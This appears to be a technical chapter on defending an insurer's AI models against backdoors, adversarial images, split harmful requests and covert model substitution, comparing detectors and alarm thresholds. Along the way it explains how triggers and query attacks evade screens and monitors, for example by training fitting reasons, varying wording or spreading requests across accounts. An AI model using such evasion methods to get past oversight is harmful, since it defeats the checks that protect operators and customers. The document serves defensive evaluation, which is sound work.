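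The signal was weaker for triggers that consist of a sentence structure, since joining two texts can alter the structure. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.937 with one probe and was 0.965 with three. BEAT also averaged above 0.96 against some common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to ignore its safety training without any backdoor. Many of these use one suffix or template for every harmful request, and that text also affects the probe, so BEAT could catch a readable template that passes a perplexity filter.

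Yi and colleagues describe the check as a single forward pass through the model, but it collects ten answers per request. The answers are short, and some services return several to one query, but a supplier that charges per answer would still charge for ten. A supplier might also suspend a customer that sends the same harmful request a million times a day, so the insurer would need the supplier's agreement first.

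For the insurer, the main limitation is that a fraudster has no reason to switch off refusals of harmful requests. A trigger that makes the model recommend payment may not affect its response to a request for hacking software. The insurer could instead attach each new claimant's text to a claim that the model always recommends refusing, such as one on an expired policy, and see whether the recommendation changes. However, Yi and colleagues tested only refusals of harmful requests, and an honest claimant's text could legitimately change the recommendation, for example by mentioning that the policy had been renewed.

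### Reasons that do not fit the answer

If a trigger has forced a language model's answer, the reasons the model gives may not fit that answer. Chain-of-Scrutiny, a 2025 method, has the model write out its reasoning and checks whether that reasoning supports the answer. Liu and Zou tested an adapted version on classifiers built from two 7-billion-parameter language models, with five tasks and four kinds of trigger, for a total of 40 combinations. The adapted version's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.25 to 0.92, and in 36 of the 40 combinations it missed at least 88% of the attacks.

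That comparison is somewhat harsh on the rival method that the researchers tested against their own. Many inputs apparently received the same score, so no threshold could separate them at the chosen false alarm rate. In the combination with a ROC-AUC of 0.92, the adapted version missed every attack and raised no false alarms. A finer score might have caught some of those attacks.

Liu and Zou's method, Groundedness Drift, checks something simpler, which is whether the stated reason comes from the input. The operator has the model return a label and a one-sentence summary in the same answer. The score is

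*D* = 1 − max(*G*ₗₑₓ, *G*ₜᶠⁱᵈᶠ)

*G*ₗₑₓ is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also appear in the input. *G*ₜᶠⁱᵈᶠ is the similarity between the summary and the closest clause of the input, giving more weight to unusual words. The operator sets a threshold for each label using a few hundred clean examples.

Suppose a claimant writes "A trolley scratched my rear door in the car park". If the model answers "refuse" and summarises the claim as "Trolley scratched rear door", all four words occur in the input and *D* is 0. If it answers "pay" with the summary "Severe collision justifies full compensation", none of the summary's words occur in the input and *G*ₜᶠⁱᵈᶠ is also 0, so *D* is 1. The poisoned examples taught the model a false label but no reason for it, so it produces a reason that has little to do with the claim.

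In 39 of the 40 combinations, Groundedness Drift had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.94 and missed fewer than 10% of the attacks. The exception used the sentence about the store as a trigger in news articles on one of the two models, and there it missed half of the attacks. The same trigger was easy to detect on the other model. Groundedness Drift flagged at most 3.7% of harmless inputs in any combination.

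These figures apply to attackers who trained the model to give only the attacker's label. Liu and Zou also trained one of the models on news articles to give the label with a reason based on the text. The ROC-AUC then fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, which is no better than chance, and 69% to 92% of the attacks went undetected at a false alarm rate of 10%.

A second check, Unsupported Groundedness, was meant to recover the signal on inputs that passed the first. The model has to quote the passages that support its answer. The operator then queries it again with the quotes alone, with the text minus the quotes, and with separate parts of the text. If the quotes support an answer such as "pay", the model should give the same answer from the quotes alone and often change it without them. This check raised the ROC-AUC to 0.63–0.67, but 46–63% of the attacks still passed, and each input took up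 to 12 queries.

If a model's explanation does not fit the input, something is probably wrong, because clean inputs seldom produce such a mismatch. An explanation that does fit is only weak evidence that the answer is sound, because the same network produces both and an attacker can train it to give a fitting explanation along with the attacker's chosen label. Even an accurate quotation from the input does not show that the answer is sound, since the quoted sentence may be the trigger.

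The reliability of this check depends on what the attacker could change. Someone who could only switch labels in an archive of old claims could not have shaped the explanations. But the recommendation model learns from written recommendations, which normally contain reasons, so an attacker who forged some of them would naturally have forged the reasons too. The insurer could instead have a human assessor or a second model from another supplier judge whether the claim supports the recommendation. This would avoid relying on the suspect model to check itself, but it would cost more.

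### Unusual certainty in the output

The scanner BAIT relies on a backdoored model's tendency to complete its planted text with abnormal confidence. ConfGuard, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026, checks for the same effect while the model answers a real request. It counts consecutive tokens whose probability exceeds 0.99, resets the count when a token falls below that level, and stops the answer when the count reaches ten.

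ConfGuard needs the probability of each chosen token but no extra queries. On one model, the average answer took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 without it, while ONION doubled the time. ConfGuard does not examine the request, so an elaborate trigger does little to help the attacker avoid detection. Wang and colleagues tested rare words, sentence structures and three writing styles as triggers on three models and three datasets. Average detection rates were between 94% and 99.8%.

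False alarm rates varied much more, even for a single model, which averaged 1.4% on one dataset and 18.6% on another. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model had seen the second dataset, or similar questions, in training, which made it unusually sure of its ordinary answers. Such confidence can greatly increase false alarms. If each token in a 50-token answer independently has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.99, the answer has about a 2% chance of containing ten such tokens in a row. If each token has a 70% chance, this rises to about 33%.

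This would matter to the insurer because claim recommendations contain many stock phrases. A clean model may be almost certain of every word in "Please refer this claim to a human assessor for further review". The insurer could exempt its standard sentences, but a fraudster could then plant one of them. Requiring a longer run would also reduce false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a run of about 14 tokens worked best on two datasets and about nine on the third.

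Like BAIT, ConfGuard is weak when the planted output is short or varied. "This claim is fully documented and should be paid today" has ten words, just enough to raise the alarm if each word is one token, but "Pay this claim today" is too short. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues planted one fixed string, a command that downloads and runs a program, and they planted two others in additional tests. The results are therefore little evidence of how well ConfGuard detects planted text that changes its wording. They propose that customers use ConfGuard to check a supplier they suspect, but the supplier's own server reports the probabilities, so a dishonest supplier could report lower ones. The check is more useful when an honest supplier has a dishonest employee or data source.

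### Which screens the insurer can run

The table below assumes claims of 60 words. The extra work is in addition to the million answers the insurer needs each day.

| Screen | What it needs | Extra work per claim | Extra work per day | Attacks that leave no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | The text of the request | 61 runs of a small model | 61 million small runs | Natural sentences, writing styles, length |
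| STRIP | Label probabilities | 10 to 100 queries | 10 to 100 million queries | Triggers that work only on some kinds of input |
| BEAT | Text answers | 10 short answers | 10 million short answers | Triggers that do not affect refusals |
| Groundedness Drift | An answer with a reason | None, but a longer answer | A million longer answers | Backdoors that also train the reason |
| Unsupported Groundedness | Answers with quotations | Up to 11 queries | About 8 to 9 million queries on harmless claims | Many backdoors that also train the reason |
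| ConfGuard | The probability of each token | None | None | Short or varied outputs |

Query prices vary, but at the $2.40 per thousand that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, ten extra queries per claim would cost $24,000 a day and a hundred would cost $240,000. The insurer can reduce this by running the costly screens only where a wrong answer would pay a fraudster. If 300,000 claims a day get "pay" and 20,000 of those are for large sums, ten extra queries on each of the 20,000 would cost $480 a day.

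For the recommendation model, Groundedness Drift is the best starting point if the supplier returns only text. It adds little overhead and performed well against attackers who had not prepared for it. The insurer can run ONION alongside it on its own computers. BEAT's overhead is justified mainly for an operator of a public chatbot, where the danger is a prompt that gets around refusals. If the supplier can return token probabilities, the insurer should request them, because ConfGuard uses them and adds almost no overhead.

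The claims sorter gives no reasons or text, which leaves only ONION for the claimant's words and a version of STRIP that counts labels for the photographs. Neither is likely to catch an adversarial photograph. ONION checks only for odd words. STRIP blends the photograph with others, which will probably destroy the effect of tiny changes made to fit one image, so the labels will vary as they would for an unaltered photograph.

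Some triggers would pass every screen in the table. Suppose the recommendation model favours payment whenever a claim for a damaged door is between 90 and 100 words long. Wen and colleagues showed that length alone can serve as a trigger, so the claim need not contain any odd words. The trigger works only on doors and does not affect refusals of harmful requests. If the poisoned examples also gave sensible reasons and worded the recommendation in many ways, the model's reasons would fit the claim and its output would contain no long run of high-probability tokens. An employee of the supplier who controlled the training examples could attempt all of this. An outsider who could only slip a few marked claims into the archive would probably have to use a simpler trigger, which these screens are more likely to catch.

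## Detecting an attack from a series of queries

An adversarial photograph hardly differs from an ordinary one, but the search for it can require a long series of near-identical queries. A stateful detector looks for such a series by comparing each new query with earlier ones.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner built an early detector of this kind in 2019. It has four steps:

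1. A small neural network, the encoder, converts each incoming image into 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers.
2. The detector stores these numbers in a history for the account that sent the image.
3. It finds the *k* stored images nearest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm and clears the history. The operator can then close the account.

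With *E*(*x*) for the encoded image and *q*₁ to *qₖ* for its nearest stored neighbours, the detector raises an alarm when

(1/*k*) · Σᵢ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*qᵢ*)‖ < *τ*

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images to place an image close to its rotated, shifted or brightened copy and far from unrelated images. The detector does not compare brightness values directly because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of them, even though the picture looks the same.

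For a toy example, suppose the encoder produces a single number, *k* is 3 and the threshold is 1. A garage's account sends six photographs, and the last four show the same door.

| Photograph | Encoded value | Distances to the three nearest | Average | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bumper | 10 | – | – | – |
| 2. Windscreen | 40 | – | – | – |
| 3. Door | 70 | – | – | – |
| 4. Door, altered | 70.3 | 0.3, 30.3, 60.3 | 30.3 | No |
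| 5. Door, altered again | 70.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 30.5 | 10.4 | No |
| 6. Door, altered again | 70.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.33 | Yes |

Averaging over several neighbours allows an honest customer to send a few photographs of the same damage without being flagged. Chen and colleagues chose *k* = 50 and set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order.

In tests on CIFAR-10, two label-only attacks were run against the detector, and the attacker could continue after each alarm. The gradient-estimation attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The boundary attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, so the detector's value depends on how many accounts the attacker would lose before succeeding.

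Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that such a detector can raise at most one alarm every *k* + 1 queries, because it has to refill its history after each alarm. For 14,720 queries and *k* = 50, the maximum is 288, so the detector raised every alarm it could against the boundary attack. They also found the same design effective against attackers who repurpose someone else's model for a different task, such as solving CAPTCHAs. That attack also requires many similar queries.

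A fraudster who ran the search through the insurer's claims system would have to buy a new policy to replace each lost account, and 288 policies are expensive. Opening an account with the model's supplier may require only an email address.

### One record for all accounts

A separate history for each account does little against an attacker who has many accounts and carries the half-finished image from one to the next. Comparing encoded images also takes longer as the history grows. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems with fingerprints that are quick to look up in a single record for all accounts.

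Blacklight first rounds the brightness values, which range from 0 to 255, to coarse steps of 50, so most tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the image, one value at a time, and hashes the contents of each window. The hash function always gives the same number for the same contents, but nobody can work backwards from the number to the contents. The operator mixes in a secret value so that an attacker cannot calculate the hashes in advance. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels yields 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps the top 50 in numerical order as the fingerprint. It flags an image that shares more than 25 of these with any stored image.

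A small change that survives the rounding affects only the windows that contain it, so the fingerprints of near-copies mostly match. Each hash also works like an index entry, so lookup time is almost independent of the number of stored images. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million others value by value, whereas Blacklight checks 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds. Fingerprints for a million images, or a day's claims, take up about 2 gigabytes.

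In tests with five attacks on four image tasks, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It raised the first alarm after an average of 2 to 7 queries for four of the attacks, and 19 to 48 for the boundary attack, which starts from a different picture. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images. When it rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Li and colleagues ran the 2019 detector in the same way on CIFAR-10. It flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. The comparison is harsh because the detector clears its history after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51, and because its designers intended operators to close accounts rather than reject single queries. The test is still fair for a service where new accounts cost almost nothing.

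Blacklight also has to clear its record from time to time, for example once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next clearing. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack would then have taken 1,092 days.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Any such detector needs a definition of "too similar". A looser definition catches more attacks but also flags more honest people who send similar inputs. For example, a claimant may retake a blurred photograph several times, or a delivery company may photograph ten identical vans after a hailstorm.

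When Li and colleagues let attackers change images four times as much as before, Blacklight detected only 40% of boundary attacks. Lowering the required number of matching hashes from 25 to 15 raised this to 95%, but false alarms rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. At a million claims a day, Blacklight would wrongly flag 7,400 honest ones. Another attack still went undetected 60% of the time.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on the detection rate *D* for a given false alarm rate *F*. The attacker adds random noise *δ* to an image, and the detector flags the result if its encoding lies within a threshold distance of the original's. The limit is

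*D* ≤ P( ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r* ), with *r* = (*K*ᵤ / *K*ₗ) · *M* / (1 − *F*)

*M* is the average distance between two natural images. The encoder multiplies distances by at least *K*ₗ and at most *K*ᵤ. In words, the detection rate cannot exceed the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than *r*, and *r* shrinks as the operator tolerates fewer false alarms. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *β* in each of *n* values, this probability equals

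γ(*n*/2, *r*²/2*β*²) / Γ(*n*/2)

where γ and Γ are the lower incomplete and complete gamma functions. A larger *β* spreads the attacker's queries further apart and lowers the limit.

In the proof, an operator who wants to keep false alarms below *F* cannot set the threshold above *K*ᵤ · *M* / (1 − *F*), because too many pairs of natural images would then fall within it. The encoder stretches the attacker's noise by a factor of at least *K*ₗ, so any noise longer than the threshold divided by *K*ₗ escapes detection.

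For realistic photographs, the limit is very loose. Noise of 1% of the brightness range in each of 150,528 values has a length of about 0.01 · √150,528, or 3.9. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by 30% of the range in each value, *M* is about 116. The formula would then allow a detector to catch practically every attack without false alarms. It explains the direction of the trade-off but not its severity in practice.

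Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a detector that uses hashes designed to reflect how an image looks, on up to a million images. For both detectors, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the noise grew. Both did poorly on ImageNet once *β* exceeded 0.01. But wider noise also gave the attacker a worse estimate of the gradient, so each step of the search made less progress.

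### Disguised queries

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector, using a method they call query blinding. The attacker alters each image before sending it, to stop the detector from recognising the images as similar while keeping the model's answers useful. Changing the brightness did not hide the attack, which succeeded 55% of the time but set off 264 alarms in about 13,500 queries, the most the detector could raise over that many queries.

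The most effective disguise came from a neural network trained to produce varied copies of an image that keep its label. With it, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and used about 13,400 queries, which set off 97 of a possible 262 alarms. At one account lost per alarm, an attacker would still have lost 97 accounts for one image.

Chen and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would pay to avoid every alarm. If the detector keeps each account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send harmless images to push out the old queries before an alarm would go off. This takes about 970,000 queries, which would have cost roughly $1,500 at Google's price at the time, compared with $20 without the detector. They concluded that attackers could weaken the defence but not defeat it, because it made each adversarial image much more expensive.

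In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a stronger method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling. Broadly, it adjusts the size of the attacker's steps and redraws queries until they differ enough to get past the detector. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added it to six existing attacks and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
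| Chen and colleagues' detector | 53–100% | Not tested |
| PIHA | 61–100% | 39–100% |
| Blacklight | 92–100% | 37–93% |
| AdvQDet | 0% | 0% |

Without the adaptive method, at most 4% of the same attacks succeeded against Blacklight. In one of the adapted attacks on CIFAR-10, Blacklight raised its first alarm after about seven queries on average, but the attack still succeeded every time. An early alarm therefore helps only if the operator can identify and stop the attacker, or if the detector also catches most of the later queries.

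AdvQDet, Wang and colleagues' own detector, uses a learned encoder and compares each image with a single record of images from all accounts. They started with CLIP, a public model that turns images into numbers, and trained it on pairs of altered copies of the same image. Some copies contained adversarial changes meant to make them look different to the encoder, so it learned to recognise disguised copies. AdvQDet flags an image if its similarity to any stored image exceeds 0.9, or 0.95 for small images. The operator can then repeat the answer it gave for the stored image. This gives an attacker no new information, while an honest customer who resends a photograph still gets a sensible answer.

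Across seven ordinary attacks and five datasets, AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. Blacklight detected 49% within three and 50% within five. However, Wang and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for AdvQDet, and a detector that flagged every image would also score close to 100%. The insurer would have to measure false alarms on its own claims before judging these results.

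*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* aims to reduce false alarms from harmless queries that look alike, such as frames from a security camera. Unlike a camera, an attacker chooses each query in response to the model's last answer, which leaves a pattern over time in the model's output probabilities. The 2026 detector first collects similar queries, using secret randomness to make them harder to disguise, and then checks for this pattern. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, whereas another recent detector reached 97% with a false alarm rate of 42%. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' method.

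A 6% false alarm rate would still be high for an operator that closed accounts automatically. The detector also needs the model's probabilities, so the supplier could run it on the claims sorter but the insurer could not.

### Attacks without a visible series

Transfer attacks and triggers may need only one query, so stopping them requires other defences. Against transfer attacks, Chen and colleagues recommend combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial images made with several other models. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of targeted transfer attacks from 18.8% to 1.0%, but raised the model's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. Targeted transfer attacks have become much stronger since then. The training also does not reveal planted triggers.

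An attacker may not care which image the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues note that if a classifier is 92% accurate, someone who tries different images can expect an error after about 13. Similarly, a fraudster could file claims with unrelated photographs until the insurer's model wrongly approved one.

Keeping a single record of queries from all accounts helps a defender detect an attack spread across several accounts, but only if the queries resemble one another. For example, a series of near-identical images of a door is suspicious even if each comes from a different account. If the queries are dissimilar, the defender needs another way to link them.

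### Harmful tasks split over many requests

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, where the series of queries usually looks different. If a model would refuse a harmful request, a user can split the task into harmless-looking parts and combine the answers. Someone forging an insurance claim might ask a chatbot how garages lay out their invoices, what a new car door costs and how people usually describe parking accidents. Each question is reasonable, and honest users ask it too.

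*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that harmful tasks split across several requests were much harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks. A monitor that kept a record of each user's requests consistently did better than one that judged each request alone, but detection became harder when the attacker mixed in more harmless requests.

Keeping a separate record for each user fails if the attacker spreads the parts over several accounts or sessions, so two recent defences search more widely. *TwinGate* (2026) looks for related requests in traffic that the operator cannot trace to individual users, and reports that it substantially outperforms earlier defences. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) retrieves related requests from a larger store before it classifies the new one.

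Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no search of this kind can fully solve the problem. If three accounts each send one of the forger's questions, they may belong to three honest people or to one forger who combines the answers elsewhere. The operator's records are identical in both cases, so no rule based on those records can distinguish them. Better analysis of the text does not help, because the text does not show who receives the answers.

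The operator may still be able to use account age to separate the attacker from honest users. If the attacker's accounts are new and most honest users who ask these questions have older ones, the operator can block new accounts without disturbing many honest people. This doesn't work if many honest users also have new accounts, because they would be blocked too.

Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks that required 365 separate pieces of work, together with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They considered a defence usable if it blocked at most 1% of those harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks while staying within these limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all by the second.

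A simple calculation shows why the limits are so restrictive. The tasks had about four parts on average. If a defence cannot distinguish an attacker's requests from harmless ones and may block only 1% of requests, the chance that all four parts get through is 0.99⁴, or 96%. If the attacker can try each part twice, with the same independent chance each time, this rises to 99.96%. Attackers can also learn from what the defence blocks. In one experiment, a program using only information about whether each request passed raised its success rate to 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that did not adapt.

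These results apply when the operator cannot link the attacker's accounts. Sun and colleagues accept that a monitor can stop a split task if it can group all the task's requests. They suggest verifying identities, making new accounts costly or controlling how customers use the answers. Stronger identity checks reduce privacy and keep some honest users out, so the operator of a public chatbot may be reluctant to require them, but an insurer already knows who its policyholders are.

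## Choosing a baseline and an alarm threshold

The insurer needs a baseline to judge whether a claim is abnormal. It could compare today's claims with past ones, the supplier's model with a trusted one, or the model's current answers with those it gave last month.

### What to compare with

Past traffic is the easiest baseline to collect, but it may already contain attacks. Suppose the insurer scores a million old claims for oddness and sets the threshold so that the top 1,000 would raise an alarm. If a fraudster filed 2,000 of the old claims, and these all scored higher than any honest one, half of them would fall below the threshold, and about half of the fraudster's later claims would pass too. The insurer can reduce this risk by having assessors check the highest-scoring claims before it sets the threshold.

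The images that honest customers send also change over time. A new phone may process photographs differently, and a hailstorm brings in thousands of similar pictures of dented roofs. Stateful detectors are especially vulnerable to such changes because, as Hooda and colleagues note, they rely on natural images being dissimilar enough to tell apart. If a change raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the insurer would hold up another 20,000 honest claims a day.

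Recalibrating every week on recent claims would keep the baseline current as customers' claims change, but it would also let a patient fraudster move the baseline by filing slightly odder claims each week. Comparing recent claims with a fixed older sample makes a slow shift visible, though assessors still have to work out whether honest customers or fraudsters caused it.

The insurer can compare the model's answer to each claim with a reference model's answer. This fails if the two models share a flaw. For example, two models fine-tuned from the same backdoored base may both respond to the trigger in the same way. A reference model from an unrelated supplier is less likely to share the trigger, but it will disagree on many honest claims. In the sabotage audit at Anthropic, Treutlein and colleagues found that even the two benign models misbehaved more often than the Claude model then in public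 use, so a comparison with that model would have made all five audited models look suspicious.

Comparing a model with its own earlier answers requires no second model. But it can reveal only changes, so a backdoor already present at the first measurement becomes part of the baseline.

### Noticing that a hosted model has changed

Hosted models change for many reasons, most of them innocent. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks in 2025, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A supplier might also quantize a model (store its weights at lower precision) to save money, or an insider might install a backdoored version.

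A customer can look for such changes by sending fixed prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. A language model's output is partly random, so two sets of answers differ even when the model has not changed. A two-sample test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built the test that later researchers use for comparison. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

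MMD² = E[*k*(*p*, *p′*)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q′*)] − 2 · E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p′* are two reference answers to the same prompt, *q* and *q′* are two answers from the service under test, E means the average, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the models are identical, an answer from the service resembles a reference answer as closely as two reference answers resemble each other, and the expression is zero.

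For example, suppose the reference answers a borderline claim with "pay" 80% of the time and "refer" 20% of the time, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two service answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.5. The statistic is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. To judge whether a measured value could be due to chance, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating the process many times. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the measured value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

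Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At the 5% significance level, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked versions of five models. They then tested 31 endpoints (points of access to a hosted model) through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers distinguishable from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. One researcher co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and state that no provider knew of the work before publication.

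The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. This is useful against backdoors planted after the insurer's first measurement, because the extra training may change ordinary answers enough to raise an alarm even if no prompt contains the trigger. However, Gao and colleagues did not try the test on a backdoor.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked the equality test on endpoints they set up themselves, so they knew which ones used a substituted model. The test gave a false alarm 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. They also audited 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprinting check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models.

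Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a swapped model. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The genuine GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B score 44.61% and 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, so a buyer who tested only those would hardly see a difference. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, where they score 14.44% and 3.33%.

### False accusations and evasion

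Suppliers sometimes add a hidden system prompt to a customer's request, which changes the wording of the answers without changing the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added three different system messages to each of five unaltered models. The equality test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases. For three of the models, a message containing only a single blank space caused this error.

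The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) gave 8 false alarms in the same cases. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test typically compares one answer from the service with 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each answer using the local copy's probabilities and ranks the answers by score. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

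Wang and colleagues propose a test that ignores wording. They offer the model several equivalent tools, such as three programs for adding a calendar entry, and record which one it picks. With 20 such tasks and 50 answers to each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. The two text-based tests did too, but this one raised only one false alarm in the 15 cases. Five models are too few to establish the false alarm rate precisely. The insurer's claims sorter also picks labels instead of writing text, so comparing those labels should be similarly insensitive to wording.

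A supplier can weaken any of these tests by sending only some requests to a substitute model. If a share *s* of the answers comes from the substitute, the gap between the two distributions shrinks to *s* times its full size, and the statistic, which squares the gap, shrinks to *s*² times its full size. With 20% substitution, the statistic falls to 4% of its full size. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that at this share the equality test flagged quantized Llama models about as often as it would flag an honest service. Wang and colleagues' test accepted GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o once half of the requests went to the genuine model.

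Cai and colleagues also warn that a supplier could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The insurer should therefore write test claims that look like ordinary ones, mix them into its traffic and replace some of them regularly.

### Cheap checks at short intervals

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the check to a single token. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the log probabilities of the reply's most likely first tokens. They then compared the averages of adjacent 24-sample windows. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes. The providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes either did not reply or would not give details, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the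 endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned them.

The team's 2026 method needs only text. It sets randomness to the minimum and searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. A slight change in the weights can break the tie, so a model that alternated between the two words settles on one. Each check collects three answers to each of five prompts and compares them with 50 stored answers per prompt.

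An unchanged model with an exact tie between two words will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so relying on a single prompt would cause many false alarms. All five prompts would give such repeats by chance in about one check in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection from one Mistral model to another.

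The insurer can adapt this to the claims sorter even if the sorter always gives the same photograph the same label. The insurer could blend a photograph that gets "pay" with one that gets "refuse", find the mixture at which the label flips, and store a few hundred borderline images made this way. If it resends them every day and many labels change at once, the model has probably changed. The insurer could not tell from the alarm whether a routine update or an attack was the cause, so it would have to ask the supplier and repeat its pre-deployment tests.

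### Ten attacks in a million claims

Suppose that 10 of the insurer's million daily claims are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless claims. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. With *π* for the share of claims that are attacks, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

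*πD* / [*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*] = 9.5 / 10,009.4 ≈ 0.1%

An assessor who spends ten minutes on each alarm can check 48 in an eight-hour day and would see a real attack about once every 22 working days.

For half of the alarms to be real, only 9.5 of the 999,990 harmless claims can trigger a false alarm, or about 1 in 105,000. In the table, the detection rate is assumed to stay at 95%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
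|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

The result also depends on how common attacks are. If there were 1,000 attacks a day instead of 10, the original detector's precision would be 8.7%. The insurer rarely knows the attack rate, so it should repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more attacks, and ROC-AUC is a poor guide to how many. Imagine two detectors. Detector A scores 80% of attacks above every harmless claim but cannot distinguish the other 20% from harmless claims. Detector B's scores for harmless claims follow a bell curve, and its scores for attacks follow the same curve shifted up by 3.29 standard deviations.

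| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 80% | 83% |
| Detection rate at 0.001% false alarms | 80% | 16% |

B has the better ROC-AUC, but at the threshold the insurer needs, it catches fewer than two of the ten daily attacks, while A catches eight. The figure to request from a vendor is therefore the detection rate at a very low false alarm rate, such as 1 in 100,000. The main results for STRIP and BEAT used false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, which are 1,000 and 5,000 times higher.

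By the rule of three, a vendor would need about 315,000 harmless claims without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 105,000. A test on a few thousand examples cannot establish a rate that low, even if it produces no false alarms.

### Combining alarms

A second check on the flagged claims can remove most false alarms. Suppose the first detector passes its 10,000 daily alarms to a second detector that catches 90% of the attacks among them and flags 1% of the harmless claims. About 8.6 attacks and 100 harmless claims remain, so assessors read about 109 claims a day, of which about 1 in 13 is an attack.

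This calculation assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If both react to rare words, an honest claim full of part codes will probably set off both. If the second detector flagged half of the harmless claims that the first had flagged, 5,000 would remain and precision would fall below 0.2%. The insurer should measure the second detector's false alarm rate on claims that the first has already flagged, and choose detectors that examine different things, such as the text and the photograph. Missed attacks can also overlap, since a well-disguised claim may get past both detectors.

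If the insurer instead ran both detectors on every claim and acted when either raised an alarm, it would catch 99.5% of attacks but flag 2% of harmless claims, again assuming independence. Gao and colleagues used both kinds of rule in their audit. An endpoint failed if it differed from the published weights on any of three sets of prompts, so they set each test's false alarm rate at a third of 1% to keep the total within 1%. But to fail, an endpoint had to differ from both the full-precision and the half-precision versions of the weights, because they accepted either as a faithful copy.

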